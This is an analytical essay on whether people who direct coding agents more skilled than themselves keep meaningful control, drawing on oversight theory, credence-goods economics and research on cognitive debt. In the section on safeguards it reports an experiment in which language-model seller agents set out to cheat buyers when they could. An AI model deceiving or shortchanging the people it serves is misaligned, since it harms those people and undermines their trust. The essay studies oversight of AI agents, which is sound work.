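# Whether people keep meaningful control over code written by agents that outperform them

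## What coding agents do and what control over code means

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task in ordinary language, plans an approach, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it considers the task done. Its supervisor is the person who directs it and decides whether to accept its work. Supervisors range from professional programmers to people who have never written code. By late 2026 the best agents write a good deal of software better than their supervisors could, which raises the question of whether those supervisors still control what they put into use. Answering it requires knowing what happens between a request and a running program, and defining control as more than having a human present.

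### One task, from request to release

A developer can influence a coding agent's work before typing a request. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found at least four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, joint planning, monitoring while the agent runs, and review afterwards. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can set controls in advance by writing a file of standing instructions and listing commands that the agent may run without asking.

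A developer can request a large change in few words. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested agents on 100 change requests written by practising engineers. The median request was 148 words long, and the median reference solution changed 471 lines. A request that short can't specify every line, so the agent decides many details that the developer never mentioned.

The developer can ask for a plan before the agent writes any of that code. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, normally without editing the source code. The developer can rewrite the plan, send it back with objections or accept it. When he accepts it, he must also choose whether to approve each edit by hand or let the agent carry on without routine questions.

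The agent then works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, using each result to decide what to do next. In Pigott's trials, the median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model. The developer can stop the agent with a keystroke at any point, or type a correction that it reads after finishing its current action. Otherwise, the loop ends when the model judges the task complete. The agent then returns what Anthropic's *Loop engineering* calls "something it believes works".

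During the loop, the agent may also stop to ask permission for a single action, such as running a command. This request is called a permission prompt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts come before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This produces many prompts, and in March 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous. Current versions start interactive sessions in this mode, so unless a developer changes the settings, a model reviews most individual actions. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

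When the loop ends, the developer has a diff, which lists the lines the agent added, changed or removed. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, the next step is a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a reviewer can see the discussion, the history of the change, the results of automated tests and scans, the diff, and a box showing what still blocks the merge.

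The next step is code review, in which a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and administrators can require approvals before anyone merges the code (GitHub, *Pull request reviews*). If GitHub's own agent, Copilot, wrote the change, the person who asked for it cannot give the required approval, so someone else must (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*). An approval does not have to come from a person, however. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot, acting as an AI reviewer, give approvals that count toward the required number. This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

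Merging makes the change part of the codebase, and release puts it in front of customers. Until then, the developer can usually reject the work easily. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the changes. Anthropic notes that the agent's actions on databases, outside services and live deployments can't be undone this way. For those, the developer depends on whatever permission rules he set beforehand.

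During this one task he has steered, negotiated, watched and approved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, names five roles a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It also argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A company can build a very capable agent that consults its user before every step. Making auto mode the starting setting is a decision to give the agent more autonomy.

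### Who supervises whom

Pigott's benchmark gives a fair idea of how good the agents are. Its tasks span 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages, and its graders check for problems that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Pigott picked the tasks because current models found them hard, so the scores probably understate performance on everyday work. The agents also remain uneven. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five of its runs.

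Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks when given up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had agents build AI systems and examined how Opus 5.5 matched or surpassed versions built by people. Like a good senior engineer, the agent measured before it designed, got a rough version running early, and checked for correctness as well as speed.

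The skill gap is the difference between how well the agent writes a piece of code and how well its supervisor could write it. It affects supervisors differently. An expert who is merely slower than the agent could have written the refund code herself and can follow every line, but she doesn't have time to read all the code the agent produces.

A programmer outside his specialty is worse off. A web developer who directs an agent to rework the payment database can read the code, run the tests and notice clumsy structure, but he doesn't know the mistakes that database engineers have learned to look for. Agents make this common, since one model will work in all 11 of Pigott's languages and few engineers know that many well.

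A person who cannot program sees only what the software does on the screen. There is less research on how such people oversee agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, interviewed 17 developers, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers expect the difficulties of oversight to be greater for people who understand agents less well.

### The shop owner's ordering site

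A shop owner might have an agent build an ordering site with customer accounts, order histories and a refund page, using a service such as Lovable, which builds web applications from a conversation. Unlike a developer on a team, she has no colleagues to review a pull request, so she decides alone whether to press the publish button.

She can test the refund page herself by placing an order, asking for her money back and checking whether the right sum arrives. If it doesn't, she can tell the agent so in plain words. Testing is worth her time. *FlowCheck* (2026) had three coding systems, including Lovable, each build four applications, one of them a shop with promo codes, and then change them in stages. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system.

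The shop owner would find it much harder to tell whether one customer could read another's records. The site keeps everyone's orders in one database, where rules called row-level security determine which users can see or change each row. If those rules are wrong, the pages may still look right, because each page loads only the signed-in customer's orders. The fault appears when someone sends the database a request that the site's own pages never send. A fault like this, which passes the available checks and shows no outward sign, is a silent defect.

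*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports an audit of 200 applications whose makers had relied on plain-language instructions to an AI, 182 of which had at least one vulnerability. Broken access control, which includes flaws that let one customer read another's records, affected 64%. The audit, from June 2026, predates the strongest current agents, so newer applications may be more secure.

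Lovable gives the shop owner some help. Before publication, it runs automatic checks that catch simple cases, such as a table with no per-row rules. More advanced checks examine whether the application's code respects the ownership of records, but they usually run only when someone starts or schedules them. If critical findings remain, she can send them to the agent to fix or, unless her workspace forbids it, publish anyway. Replit, a similar service, also includes a security review in its publishing steps. Lovable (2026) wrote that too many builders lack "the expertise, or the patience" to deal with security.

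### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where people feared that a person might be present but contribute nothing. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* applies this concern to systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities, where involving a person does not guarantee that the person is effective. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. A developer who clicks through permission prompts without reading them is doing much the same thing.

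They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons and facts that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Code can fail in the same way. A refund function may pass every test because the tests contain only full-price orders, then refund the full price to a customer who used a discount code.

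The reasons can be those of designers, programmers or legislators as well as the supervisor's own. For example, an ordering site might respond to privacy law requirements that its owner has never thought about. The reasons can also be bad ones, since a system can be under meaningful control and serve a bad purpose.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. She need not be close to the events in time or space, so an engineer who designed the access rules months ago could qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for it, and commanders who accept that responsibility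 but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example satisfies the condition. The same could happen with an app builder and its customers, if the company's engineers know what the scans miss but leave responsibility to a customer who assumes that a clean scan means a safe site.

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole chain of people and machines. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when one overseer is effective, a term they treat as synonymous with "meaningful" in this setting. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and give four jointly necessary and sufficient conditions for effectiveness.

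Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Someone supervising a coding agent has it if she can stop the agent, reject its changes or withdraw a release. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A reviewer's right to object would also be a pseudo-option if the team always overrode her, and so would a veto that came after the agent had altered the live database.

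Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation for the purpose: what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would achieve. According to *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), epistemic access to code depends on knowing the project well enough to judge where a change fits and what else it may affect.

Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion and tedium undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Approving a long series of harmless commands from a coding agent must be similarly tedious.

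Fitting intentions, the last of the four conditions, means wanting to do the job properly. A developer who has promised a feature by Friday and is also its only reviewer has a conflict of roles, even if he is honest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on these conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

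Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because it works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to know what to do and to succeed in doing it. They add that someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, "if they even can be effective at all". That doubt matters a lot for a supervisor whom the agent outperforms. How much she needs to know varies with the stakes, since effectiveness on their account comes in degrees and depends on context.

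The shop owner has causal power because she can decline to publish. We can assume she also has self-control and good intentions. She has good epistemic access to how her site handles refunds but almost none to whether it keeps records private, so she has meaningful control over refunds but not over privacy. The chain as a whole might still pass the tracing test if someone else understands the privacy of the records, such as the security professional Lovable suggests consulting for sensitive data.

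### Authorship, understanding and accountability

Control over code is different from authorship, which is about who wrote it. By default, Claude Code adds a line to its changes crediting the agent, but users can turn this off. Doing so removes the credit from the record without affecting the supervisor's power over the change.

Understanding software means having what Chou and colleagues call project comprehension, a working grasp of how and why a system operates and how its parts relate. Cognitive debt is the gradual loss of this understanding as code accumulates faster than people take it in. A person can have either understanding or control without the other. A junior engineer may see exactly what is wrong with a change but have no say in whether it merges. An airline pilot has a say over a collision-avoidance system that engineers and inspectors understand far better than she does.

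Accountability is the obligation to explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences. Unlike power or knowledge, it can be assigned to someone just by putting it in writing. Lovable tells its customers, "You are still responsible for your app's security." If the records leak, the shop owner will owe her customers an explanation for a fault she could not have found by using her own site.

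## The view that directing and accepting the work is enough

People have long commissioned work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who hires an architect describes the house she wants, comments on the drawings, and accepts the finished building or makes the builder put it right. She can't calculate the load on a beam, but few would deny that she decided what got built. Some people who work with coding agents think a supervisor is likewise in control of software if she sets the goals, approves the plan, and accepts or refuses the result, however wide the skill gap.

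Erik Schluntz of Anthropic makes this case in his 2025 talk *Vibe coding in prod*. Vibe coding means describing software in plain language and accepting the code largely unread. Schluntz asks how a chief technology officer manages an expert in a field she doesn't know, or how a chief executive checks an accountant's work, and answers that people solved such problems long ago. He suggests that the technology officer write acceptance tests, which check what the finished work does without requiring her to understand how. He also compares code to the low-level instructions that a compiler produces, which programmers know about but hardly ever read.

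Such a supervisor does well on several of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. She has causal power, since nothing goes live until she accepts it. She also knows things the agent doesn't. Whether a customer who returns half an order should get the postage back depends on how she wants to run her shop, and reading the code would not help her decide. Plan approval lets her settle questions like this before the agent writes any code, when changing course is easiest. If control required the ability to do the work, much ordinary management would also fail the test. A hospital director who couldn't perform surgery, for example, would have no control over the surgeons.

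### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read the transcript of each session, listed the meaningful decisions and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

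That is roughly how a client and an architect divide their work. However, the percentages give every decision equal weight. On the shop owner's site, the rule that keeps one customer from reading another's orders would probably count as execution because it is a detail of the code, but it may matter more than anything she planned.

The model also rated how well each person knew the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. A high rating did not require programming skill. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and caught the month-end case it mishandled.

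Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to the code) or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those led by novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

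Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. This may be because directing an agent resembles their usual work, but Anthropic notes that managers may also be more likely to write that they got what they asked for.

These results give some support to the view that direction is enough. Knowing the business seems to matter more than knowing how to code, and a working knowledge brings most of the benefit. The shop owner knows when a customer is owed money, so she would not count as a novice on refunds. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, which may inflate the link between them. For example, someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as hard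 evidence of success.

The transcripts also don't show faults that nobody in the session noticed. If the ordering site had a broken access rule that no test covered, the agent could commit the code, the shop owner could write that it looks great, and her session would count as a verified success. A software engineer might have noticed the fault and objected, which would have counted as evidence of failure. The small gap between occupations may therefore mean that people outside software get code that is nearly as good, or that they notice fewer of its faults. Anthropic can't tell which explanation is right because it could not observe what happened to the code afterwards.

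### How people steer agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work for 45 minutes each on tasks they chose themselves, and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13 were working within their own field, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made.

Three developers on unfamiliar tasks behaved more like clients. They specified what they wanted and let the agent lead the work. They did not necessarily read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour sceptically. Two refused software packages the agent tried to install. The third used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, to sort out faulty code. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the existing system.

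These developers kept much of their control through planning. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their own expertise was critical to using agents well. Twelve mentioned agents replacing human expertise or decisions, and all twelve thought agents were unsuitable for this.

Professionals do sometimes direct an agent without reading its code, but the three who did so had five to nine years of experience and drew on it. The shop owner wouldn't know which packages to refuse. The nine who could judge the code easily all chose to read it, which suggests they didn't think direction was enough.

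Habits may have changed since Huang and colleagues gathered their data between August and October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison had long distinguished vibe coding from the careful professional use of agents, but in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he describes a "disturbing realization" that the two have started to converge in his own work.

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments with 737 people on a separate question, whether human direction improves the result. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a language for describing images in code. In each round, an instructor compared the current picture with the target and wrote an instruction, which GPT-5 turned into new code. A selector then kept either the new picture or the previous one. Other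 people rated how closely the pictures matched the target.

In the main comparison, either people or GPT-5 filled both roles for 15 rounds. The two did about equally well at first, but then the pictures improved under human direction and got worse under GPT-5's. People wrote about 18 words at a time, mostly about what to change, while GPT-5 wrote about 755, mostly describing the animal. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not help.

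The researchers then split the instructing and selecting between people and GPT-5. GPT-5 could do the selecting with little or no loss of quality when people gave the instructions. A human selector improved the pictures made under GPT-5's instructions, but they still fell short of those that people had directed. This is better evidence for the value of setting goals than for that of accepting or refusing results. Claude Opus 4.5 was a better instructor than GPT-5, though still worse than people. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the human lead may have shrunk.

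The task itself is a more serious limit. A drawing of a giraffe has nothing like the shop's customer database, so people who couldn't read SVG could still judge everything that mattered by looking at the picture.

### Checking and making

People can judge such pictures without being able to code them because checking is often much easier than making. Sorting a million items takes about 20 million comparisons with a good general method. Confirming that the list is in order takes only 999,999, because the checker just compares each item with the next, and the checker doesn't need to know how the sorting method works. If software is like this, the skill gap matters less than it seems, because the supervisor only has to check.

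Even with sorting, she has to know what to check. A program that returned a million zeros would pass a check that the list is in order, so she must also confirm that the sorted list contains the same items as the original. She could run the first check without realizing that she needs the second.

The advantage shrinks further when a program can be in too many states to try them all. Thirty yes/no settings, such as whether a customer has a discount code or wants the order gift-wrapped, give about 1.07 billion combinations (2^30). Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take more than twelve days, and many programs have far more than thirty settings. In practice, testers therefore try only a sample, which works well for catching common faults. But a fault that appears only when ten of the settings have particular values affects one combination in 1,024, and a thousand tests chosen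 at random would miss it about 38% of the time.

This kind of testing cannot confirm some requirements. "No stranger can ever read this record" is a claim about every request that anyone could send. One successful attempt would refute it, but the shop owner could try the page a thousand times, fail to get in, and still not know that it was true. Someone with the skill to read the access rules has an easier job, since one short rule may govern every request for a record. Checking the code may therefore still be easier than writing it, but only for someone with that skill.

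The acceptance tests that Schluntz recommends to the technology officer work best when the supervisor decides what they should cover. *Position*, a paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues on what research on coding agents neglects, points out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an agent. The agent usually writes the tests along with the code, so they are not independent evidence that the code is right, and the developer has to check whether they capture what she meant. Wang and colleagues also think users have too little control if they can only accept or reject finished work. They want agents to pause during the task when the user has a real choice to make.

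### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

Economists have studied credence goods, which are goods or services, such as car repairs, whose quality the buyer may not be able to judge even after buying them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. By contrast, a buyer can inspect clothes before paying for them and can judge a wine by drinking it.

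Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe how experts can exploit this. A mechanic can do too little, do more than the car needs, or charge for work he never did. They also cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family was.

That finding is a problem for the client analogy. Patients can generally accept or refuse an operation, which is the power the view relies on, but they seem to accept operations that better-informed people would decline.

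Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, list software among their prime examples. Whether the label fits the shop owner's site depends on the part of the site. She can learn whether the refund page works by using it, as she would with the wine, but the privacy of her customers' records is a credence good. An agent that leaves out an access rule has done too little, like the mechanic who makes an insufficient repair. Agents can also do too much. Wang and colleagues found that even when agents solved a problem, their changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions, which leaves a reviewer with more to check.

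In the economists' models, the expert knows what the customer needs and cheats her for profit, whereas a coding agent earns nothing by omitting an access rule and may do so by mistake. This difference matters little to the shop owner, who can't tell good work from bad in either case. In one respect she is worse off than the mechanic's customer, who at least finds out whether the car runs, because she may not discover the missing rule until someone leaks the records.

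### Safeguards for clients and supervisors

Clients manage despite all this because their own judgement isn't the only safeguard. In many places an architect needs a licence, an inspector visits the site, and a client whose roof falls in can sue. A supervisor's approval of code can count for as much as a client's approval of a building only if agents work under similar safeguards.

Liability seems to matter most, at least in the laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people trade a credence good. In the basic version of the market, sellers could provide too little, and they did so in more than half of the cases where the buyer needed the better service. The market achieved less than 20% of the possible gains. A rule obliging sellers to solve the buyer's problem raised that share to more than 80%. Letting buyers see which service they had received, but not whether it was the one they needed,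 made almost no difference. A supervisor who can't read code learns even less from a diff, because she can't tell what the agent did, let alone whether it was enough.

The liability rule worked so well partly because the sellers in the experiment had no way to break it. Outside the laboratory, a buyer has to discover the fault and prove it. An agent can't pay damages, so a person or a company must bear the cost, and Lovable leaves it with the shop owner.

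Liability also worked when the traders were AI agents. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran a similar market with GPT-5.1 agents as both buyers and sellers. In single rounds, most markets without liability broke down. The selling agents aimed to cheat buyers when they could, unless the researchers had given them goals that included the buyers' interests. This suggests that instructions strongly affect how an agent behaves, but a game with payoffs is weak evidence about how often coding agents cut corners.

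Human experts have something comparable in the Hippocratic oath, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer count among the safeguards against insufficient treatment. A stronger version may be possible with agents. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. When buyers could see the objective, experts whose models put the good of both sides first won customers from selfish rivals, and the market outperformed one made up only of people. That gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. If her agent's objective were disclosed, the shop owner would know what it was aiming at, but even an agent with the best possible objective can get an access rule wrong.

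Licences deal with competence. An architect earns one by showing she can do the work and can lose it by doing the work badly. The nearest counterpart for agents is a benchmark, which is much weaker. Pigott's results showed that an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail at it the next time. A high score also gives nobody the authority to withdraw an agent that does bad work.

Reputation is a poorer basis for trusting agents than for trusting human teams. According to *Vibe Coding and Agentic Engineering Are Blurring*, a summary of Willison's post, he has begun to treat agents the way engineers at a large company treat another team, using its service without reading the code unless something breaks. It bothers him that human teams earn reputations, whereas "Claude Code does not have a professional reputation!" Even if it had one, a reputation can reflect only the faults that users notice.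 In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect on efficiency. Erlei and Meub found small and inconsistent effects among AI agents.

The safeguard the shop owner could most easily arrange is a second opinion. She might have another company's model check the finished site. This would help only if the second model caught what the first had missed, and Hu and colleagues' experiments give some reason for caution. GPT-5 scored the pictures made under human and AI direction about the same, although human raters saw a clear difference. A security professional could read the access rules and judge them independently. The shop owner would then be relying, as an architect's client does, on someone who understands the part that she does not.

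## The view that control requires understanding the code

Some programmers and researchers think that directing and accepting the work isn't enough for control, because software often has to change after it is finished. Unlike an architect's client, who rarely alters her house once it is built, the owner of an ordering site alters it all the time as tax rules change, couriers raise their prices and customers ask for new ways to pay. On this view, a person who doesn't understand a program can start and stop it but can't govern it. Governing it means deciding over months and years how it should change, with some idea of what each change will do to the rest.

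### Programs and the people who understand them

Naur (1985) gave the classic statement of this view, long before coding agents existed. *Programming as Theory Building* argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the code is secondary. Naur called this knowledge a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

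Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the full code, extensive notes on the design and the right to consult the first group. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that would have wrecked the design. The first group saw this at once and pointed to simple solutions within the existing structure, which the documentation had discussed at length. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made that structure useless.

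Naur thought that extending a program well depends on seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He argued that people can't reduce this sense of similarity to rules, just as they can't write down how to recognise a face. Suppose a café asks the shop owner to let it pay for its orders in instalments. An agent could add this feature in many ways that all pass the same tests. Someone who has the theory of the site would remember that the refund page assumes one payment per order, and would see which of those ways fit the design and which merely patch it.

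In Naur's terms, a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. People can still easily start and stop a dead program, so its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. If an agent built the ordering site and no person ever learned why it works as it does, then the site was never alive on Naur's account.

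### What automation leaves to people

Naur wrote about what programmers know. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how people lose such knowledge when a machine takes over their work. She had in mind industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must watch the system and take over when it fails, which usually requires more skill than running it normally. But skills fade when people don't use them, and people learn how a process works only by working with it and seeing the results. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Bainbridge feared that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills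 they had gained from manual control, which later generations could not be expected to have.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A worse problem arises if the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. The operator can't check decisions as fast as the computer makes them, so she can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is a poor standard for checking the computer. Bainbridge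 called this an impossible task, and also concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely intervene.

A developer who steps in only when the agent is stuck is in much the same position. She gets the bugs the agent couldn't fix, in code she has had little reason to look at. But many of the difficulties Bainbridge describes come from having to act within seconds or minutes, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers without that pressure. A reviewer can usually spend a morning on a pull request, unless the site is down. Extra time won't restore a skill she has lost, though.

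### Cognitive debt

Programmers now call the loss that Naur and Bainbridge described "cognitive debt". According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe teams that ship immature code quickly and work more slowly later as a result. The term "cognitive debt" came from a study of essay writing in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people, and it referred there to an individual's mental engagement. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) uses it similarly, for the recall, comprehension and ownership that a person loses when an AI does the work.

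Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies the term "cognitive debt" to teams. She had helped to popularise it in two blog posts that February. In the first, she contrasted it with technical debt, which lies in the code. Even if agents write code that is easy to follow, she argued, the people in charge may still have "lost the plot". In the second, she defined cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between a system's evolving structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works and how it can change. By this definition, a team can build up cognitive debt without forgetting anything, because the code can change without the team's understanding keeping up.

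Storey's example is a team of students building a product in her entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

This example involves only one team of students, and the diagnosis comes from their teacher. Storey acknowledges that the code may well have been messy too, and a stronger agent might have made the changes safely. The story clearly shows what losing control of a program looks like, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

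*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar accounts in 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. The writers often described a debt that went unnoticed while the code worked and passed its tests, until someone had to change or explain it. One said that a ten-minute fix could become a four-hour investigation when nobody understood the system. The sources are not all independent, because the number of articles peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's first post, and many were responses to it. Tavantzis and colleagues chose not to count how often each complaint appeared.

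Simon Willison's account is one of the most useful because it shows that an experienced programmer can lose track of code he could have read but didn't. In February 2026, he wrote that he had been prompting an agent to build whole features without reviewing how it implemented them (Willison, 2026). This worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects and no longer had a firm idea of what they could do or how they worked. Each new feature became harder to reason about, until he couldn't decide with confidence where to go next.

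### Knowing what to ask for

Willison had trouble directing the work, which people who don't read code expect to keep doing. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, separates two reasons for understanding what an agent builds. One is to verify that the work is correct, and he accepts that agents are getting better at doing this themselves. The other is to participate, since a project takes many rounds with the agent and knowing the system helps a person think of what to do in the next one.

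Suppose the ordering site keeps every past version of an order, and the shop owner wants fewer arguments with customers about what they bought. She could ask for a page that shows customers what they changed and when, but the idea may never occur to her if she doesn't know the old versions exist. If the agent suggests the page, the agent is setting the direction and she is only approving it.

Thoughtworks' *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) gives real examples of how a developer's knowledge shapes what she asks an agent to do. When a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit, whereas the developer wanted to know why the build needed so much. Another time, the agent tried to convert every component of a web interface to a new technology at once, whereas the developer would have started with one to find out early whether the technology suited the project.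 Today's agents are much better than the early 2025 ones in these examples, but the examples still show that an experienced supervisor asks for different work as well as spotting faulty lines.

The loss that Willison describes is compatible with Anthropic's finding that people who know the task well do better with Claude Code, whatever their occupation. Anthropic measured success within single sessions, whereas the loss builds up over many features.

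### The argument and its premises

The case for this view comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who rely on a program will need to change it, and someone has to decide which changes to make.
2. To decide well, that person must grasp what the program does, why it is as it is and what a change would affect.
3. Once people have lost this grasp, they cannot fully recover it from the code and its documentation.
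4. A supervisor who directs an agent without following its work does not gain this grasp, and gradually loses any she had.

Therefore, such a supervisor can start and stop the program but cannot govern it.

The first premise is true of most software that people depend on, but not of a script that someone runs once and deletes. Some practitioners in Tavantzis and colleagues' review accept a shallower understanding of such code. Willison (2026) makes a similar exception for simple features, such as fetching data from a database and displaying it, because anyone who tries such a feature can make a very good guess at how it works.

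The second premise is plausible, but it requires less understanding of the code than it seems to. Part of Naur's theory is knowledge of the world that the program serves, and the shop owner knows her shop better than any engineer does. Storey accepts that people may not need to understand the details of the implementation, and one practitioner in the review thought that not knowing the design did more harm than not knowing the details. So the premise requires more knowledge than the shop owner has, but nobody needs to have read every line. Someone needs to know which records the site keeps, who may see them and what depends on what.

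I would not expect the third premise to survive in Naur's own wording.

Naur said that restoring a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but he also made the milder claim that such revivals are costly and likely to produce a different theory. His evidence was two cases from experience, both with only human readers. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite position. It argues that because agents keep nothing in mind between sessions, a program's theory has to be stored outside minds, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) builds on an older tradition which holds that well-written prose can convey a program's theory. A modern agent might well have found the facilities that Naur's newcomers overlooked, since the documentation covered them.

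But no reader can recover a reason nobody wrote down. Suppose the ordering site refuses refunds after 90 days. This rule could be the owner's policy, a limit set by the payment company or a guess by the agent, and the code would be the same in each case. Storey uses the term "intent debt" for the lack of recorded goals and reasons, and warns that they sometimes can't be recovered later. Naur preferred to discard a dead program and write a new one, and agents have made rewriting much easier. Even then, someone must decide whether the new site should keep the 90-day rule.

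The fourth premise depends on how people work. Programmers have to understand at least some of the code they write by hand, but they can accept an agent's code without understanding it. Tavantzis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people steered by AI completed their tasks but were less able to explain them. A supervisor can make up for this by studying what the agent has done, though this takes some of the time she saved. The argument therefore applies to people who accept code unread and keep no record of the reasons behind it, but not to everyone who delegates the writing.

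### Systems that nobody fully understands

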